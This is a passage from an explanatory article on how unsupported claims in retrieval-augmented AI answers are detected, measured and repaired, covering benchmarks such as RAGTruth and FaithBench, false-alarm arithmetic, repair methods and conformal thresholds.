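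The judge then reads the whole source and decides again. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the judge receives that window as a hint but has to find the evidence again. For example, a company's help pages might state in separate places that only the free trial can be extended, that only verified new users are eligible, and that they can get one extension of seven days. If no window contains all three sentences, the first pass finds no support for the claim that verified new users can extend the trial once by seven days. The second pass can combine the sentences and accept the claim.

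RT4CHART returns the evidence for each verdict, so a person can check it. LettuceDetect, a small model, labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported but doesn't show the relevant part of the source. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, RT4CHART cost about one US cent per answer.

### RAGTruth and its missing labels

Many detectors are trained or tested on *RAGTruth* (2024), a dataset of about 18,000 model-written responses that answer questions, summarize news articles or describe structured data. According to *LUMINA* (2025), the responses came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. People marked the exact stretches of text, or spans, that lacked support.

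The labels separate *conflict*, where the answer contradicts the source, from *baseless information*, which the source doesn't contain. Either can be evident or subtle. In an example from *LettuceDetect* (2025), the source refers to the "lowest 75% or highest 25%" and the answer to the "highest 75%", which is an evident conflict. A subtle conflict might replace a word with one that implies something more serious. Shen reports that in the question-answering part, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of Llama 2 7B's had at least one marked span.

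The annotators missed many unsupported spans. When a later project, RAGTruth++, re-examined 408 of the answers, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then produced RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers nearly the whole test set. They found unsupported text in 676 answers that had no marked spans, nearly 40% of all such answers. In one, the source reported an illness among 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew".

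The table shows results on both revised sets. An answer counts as unsupported if any part of it is unsupported. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the same question ten more times and checks whether the answers disagree.

| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | RAGTruth-Enhance recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Vectara's detector | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
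| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3% | 14.3% | 100% | 16.7% |

RT4CHART caught far more of the unsupported answers but raised more false alarms. About 59% of the answers in RAGTruth-Enhance contain something unsupported, so RT4CHART must have wrongly flagged roughly 37% of the fully supported ones. With GLM-4.7 as the judge instead, recall rose to 99.2%, but RT4CHART wrongly flagged about 73% of the supported answers.

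The comparison may also favor RT4CHART. A language model chose which labels Yu and colleagues would review, and it may flag the same kinds of errors as RT4CHART's judge. LettuceDetect was trained on the original labels, so it learned to accept many of the errors that the new labels mark.

Some detectors are much worse at finding claims that contradict the source than claims that add to it. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports a recall of 75.8% for evident and 82.9% for subtle baseless text, but only 15.8% for evident and 18.3% for subtle conflicts. A contradiction often repeats most of the source's wording, so a method that looks for matching text in the source will probably find a match despite the conflict.

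Checking names and numbers separately should help with such cases. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares each name, number or noun phrase with the source by wording, meaning and value. It then repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing the best piece of evidence. Three detectors trained on these scores reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88 on RAGTruth. But a number check alone would pass the bridge's false total length of 310 metres, because the passage contains that number.

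### Summaries that detectors disagree about

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, *FaithBench*, from summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. Ten models wrote its 660 summaries of 66 passages, and people with experience in the field marked the errors. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on supported and on unsupported summaries, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 Turbo did best with 57.7%, GPT-4o scored 56.3%, and the three versions of MiniCheck scored 50.5% to 55.0%.

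Selecting cases this way lowers the scores of the detectors used for the selection, including GPT-4o. MiniCheck wasn't used for the selection and did no better, so the summaries do seem to be hard. But most ordinary summaries are easier, so the result doesn't show how well detectors do on them.

FaithJudge gives judges human-marked summaries as examples. Tamber and colleagues found that these examples raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on FaithBench by 23 points, to 79.5%, and that o3-mini reached 84.0% with them. GPT-4o's gain was larger than the 4.5-point gap between the two models, which suggests that the examples contributed more than the change of model.

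### Why half the flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate checker produces many false alarms when most claims are supported. Suppose 110 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, close to the rate Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews, and the checker catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 88 unsupported claims and 89 supported ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
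|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| Supported | 89 | 801 | 890 |
| Total | 177 | 823 | 1,000 |

Half of the 177 flags are wrong. The checker has still been useful, because only 2.7% of the claims that passed are unsupported, compared with 11% before. If u is the share of claims that are unsupported, r the checker's recall and f the share of supported claims it wrongly flags, then

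precision = r × u / [r × u + f × (1 − u)]

A checker's flags are less often right when the answering model makes fewer unsupported claims. Suppose a checker catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 98 others, so only 14% of its flags are right. Longer answers are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If the checker's errors are independent, an answer with 20 supported claims has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing without one.

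False alarms also inflate the reported share of unsupported claims, here from 11% to 17.7%. This can be corrected if the checker's error rates are known, but *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic checkers' estimates of accuracy are off by different amounts for different systems. Error rates measured on one model's answers may therefore give the wrong correction for another's.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

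A flag helps the reader only if someone acts on it. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three automatic repairs. A detector based on Llama 2 13B first flagged 916 of RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers as faulty. It caught 78.5% of the answers labelled as containing errors and missed the other 203, so these were not repaired. A rule-based program split the 916 flagged answers into 7,926 claims. The open model Qwen2.5-32B then compared each claim with the source and selected 3,014 for repair.

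The simplest repair deletes every marked claim. The second replaces the claim with the source text that overlaps it most, and deletes the claim if that text fails a recheck. The third has a smaller Qwen model rewrite the claim. If the rewrite fails the recheck, this method tries replacement and then deletion. The recheck rejects edited text that contains any name, number or date missing from the source, and then tests the text for support again.

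In one summary, the marked claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both. Replacement produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison," and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." A better splitter would have separated the two facts, so deletion would have removed only the date.

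Three language models judged the results. The last three rows show the share of answers that each judge still considered unsupported.

| | Unchanged | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Claims kept or repaired | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Unsupported, Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Unsupported, Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
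| Unsupported, Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked deletion as the most effective repair and rewriting as the least, but deletion removed more than a third of the text. Even with rewriting, more than half of the marked claims were deleted because no repair passed the second check. Repair also doesn't always leave useful text, as when replacement turned a claim about a restaurant's ambiance into a sentence about its menu. Nobody measured whether readers found the repaired answers complete or helpful.

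The percentages are unreliable. Of the answers that RAGTruth marks as clean, the three judges accepted only 25.6%, 21.6% and 2.3%. Missing labels probably explain part of this disagreement, but they hardly explain why one judge rejected nearly every answer.

Repair also changed answers that may not have needed it. RAGTruth labels 176 of the 916 answers as clean, and the system edited 83.5% of these. Deletion removed about a quarter of their text on average. The checker's errors probably explain these edits. Its AUROC was 0.88, but at the chosen threshold its recall was 85.8% and its precision only 40.1%. It wrongly flagged about 27% of the supported claims, according to RAGTruth's incomplete labels.

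### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The threshold of 0.5 in that study was a guess. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how to use conformal prediction, a general statistical method, to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a set rate. An operator collects answers to n questions, splits them into claims, scores each claim and has someone label it as supported or not. For each answer, the operator finds the lowest cutoff that removes every unsupported claim. If the scores in the bridge answer are 0.9 for the year, 0.8 for the span, 0.6 for the designer and 0.3 for the railway, and the designer is the highest-scoring unsupported claim, the cutoff is 0.6. The system keeps only claims that score higher, which are the year and the span.

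The operator sorts the n cutoffs from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the acceptable error rate. For 19 labelled answers and α = 0.1, k is 18. If a new question resembles the labelled ones, the cutoff its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions among theirs. In 18 of the 20, the chosen threshold is high enough, which gives a probability of 90%. In general,

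P(every claim left in a new answer is supported) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee applies to whole answers, so α = 0.1 allows one answer in ten to contain any number of unsupported claims. An answer with every claim removed counts as a success. The guarantee holds on average over possible questions and sets of labelled answers, so the error rate can be higher on a difficult subject or with an unlucky set. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, which used about 25 labelled answers at a time, the success rate varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

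The method works with any score, but a poor score requires a higher threshold, which removes more supported claims. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 answer each question five more times and scored each claim by how many of these answers contained it. They checked the claims with Google searches, so their guarantee covers whether claims are true, not whether a supplied document supports them. For biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from 25–30% to 80%. For Natural Questions, removing about a quarter raised that share by about 15 points.

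Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the method to systems that search several times. They used a score that Feng and colleagues had proposed the year before. If x is the question, c the claim and d a retrieved document,

score(c) = highest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over all documents

where sim measures the similarity of two embeddings and negative values count as zero. This rewards claims that resemble a relevant document, whether or not the document entails them. At a 95% target, 96–97% of answers passed, up from 56–76% without filtering, but only 4–31% of the claims survived and half or more of the answers were empty.

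In a second study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), an agent decided when to search again. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model.

| Question set and target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| Natural Questions, 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
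| Natural Questions, 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA, no filter | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
| TriviaQA, 90% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 89.4% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

At the 95% target on Natural Questions, 11% of the non-empty answers still contained an unsupported claim. The guarantee allows this because it also counts the 83% of answers that were empty. Each set had only 60 questions, 30 of which were used to choose the threshold. GPT-6 Luna labelled its own claims, so the percentages measure agreement with its labels. If it labels an unsupported claim as supported, the threshold will let similar claims through.

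The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the labelled and new questions could have come in any order from the same pool. Changing the answering model or the kind of question can violate this assumption. Chen and colleagues set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The success rate could then fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled set restored the success rate but left many more answers empty.

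### False sources, missing evidence and ambiguous claims

A verifier that compares claims only with the retrieved text accepts the bridge's wrong span and flags its true designer. An automatic repair would then delete the designer's name. Yu et al. and Jia et al. both acknowledge that incomplete retrieval limits their methods. A second search might find the engineer's drawings, but it can fail in the same ways as the first.

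People can disagree about whether a source supports a claim, even when the source is complete and correct. Seo and colleagues found that at least 9.1% of their test claims were ambiguous, even after a language model had removed many unclear statements. In one case, a claim mentioned the "Red Devils" and the source only "United". A reader who knows that the Red Devils are Manchester United would accept the claim, but another reader might not. Other cases were ambiguous because the claim rounded 1000.3 to 1000, or because a word had several meanings. Two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 most doubtful claims.

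Bao and colleagues gave their annotators two extra labels for such cases. "Questionable" marks text that reasonable people might judge differently, and "benign" marks an addition that the source doesn't support but that common knowledge or logic does. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators reached 0.75 on the clear cases and 0.58 once questionable text had its own category. Before they discussed their differences, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. The ranking of models also depends on which labels count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only clear, unwanted errors counted, with unsupported text in 49% of its summaries. When questionable and benign text counted too, the figure rose to 84% and it ranked seventh.
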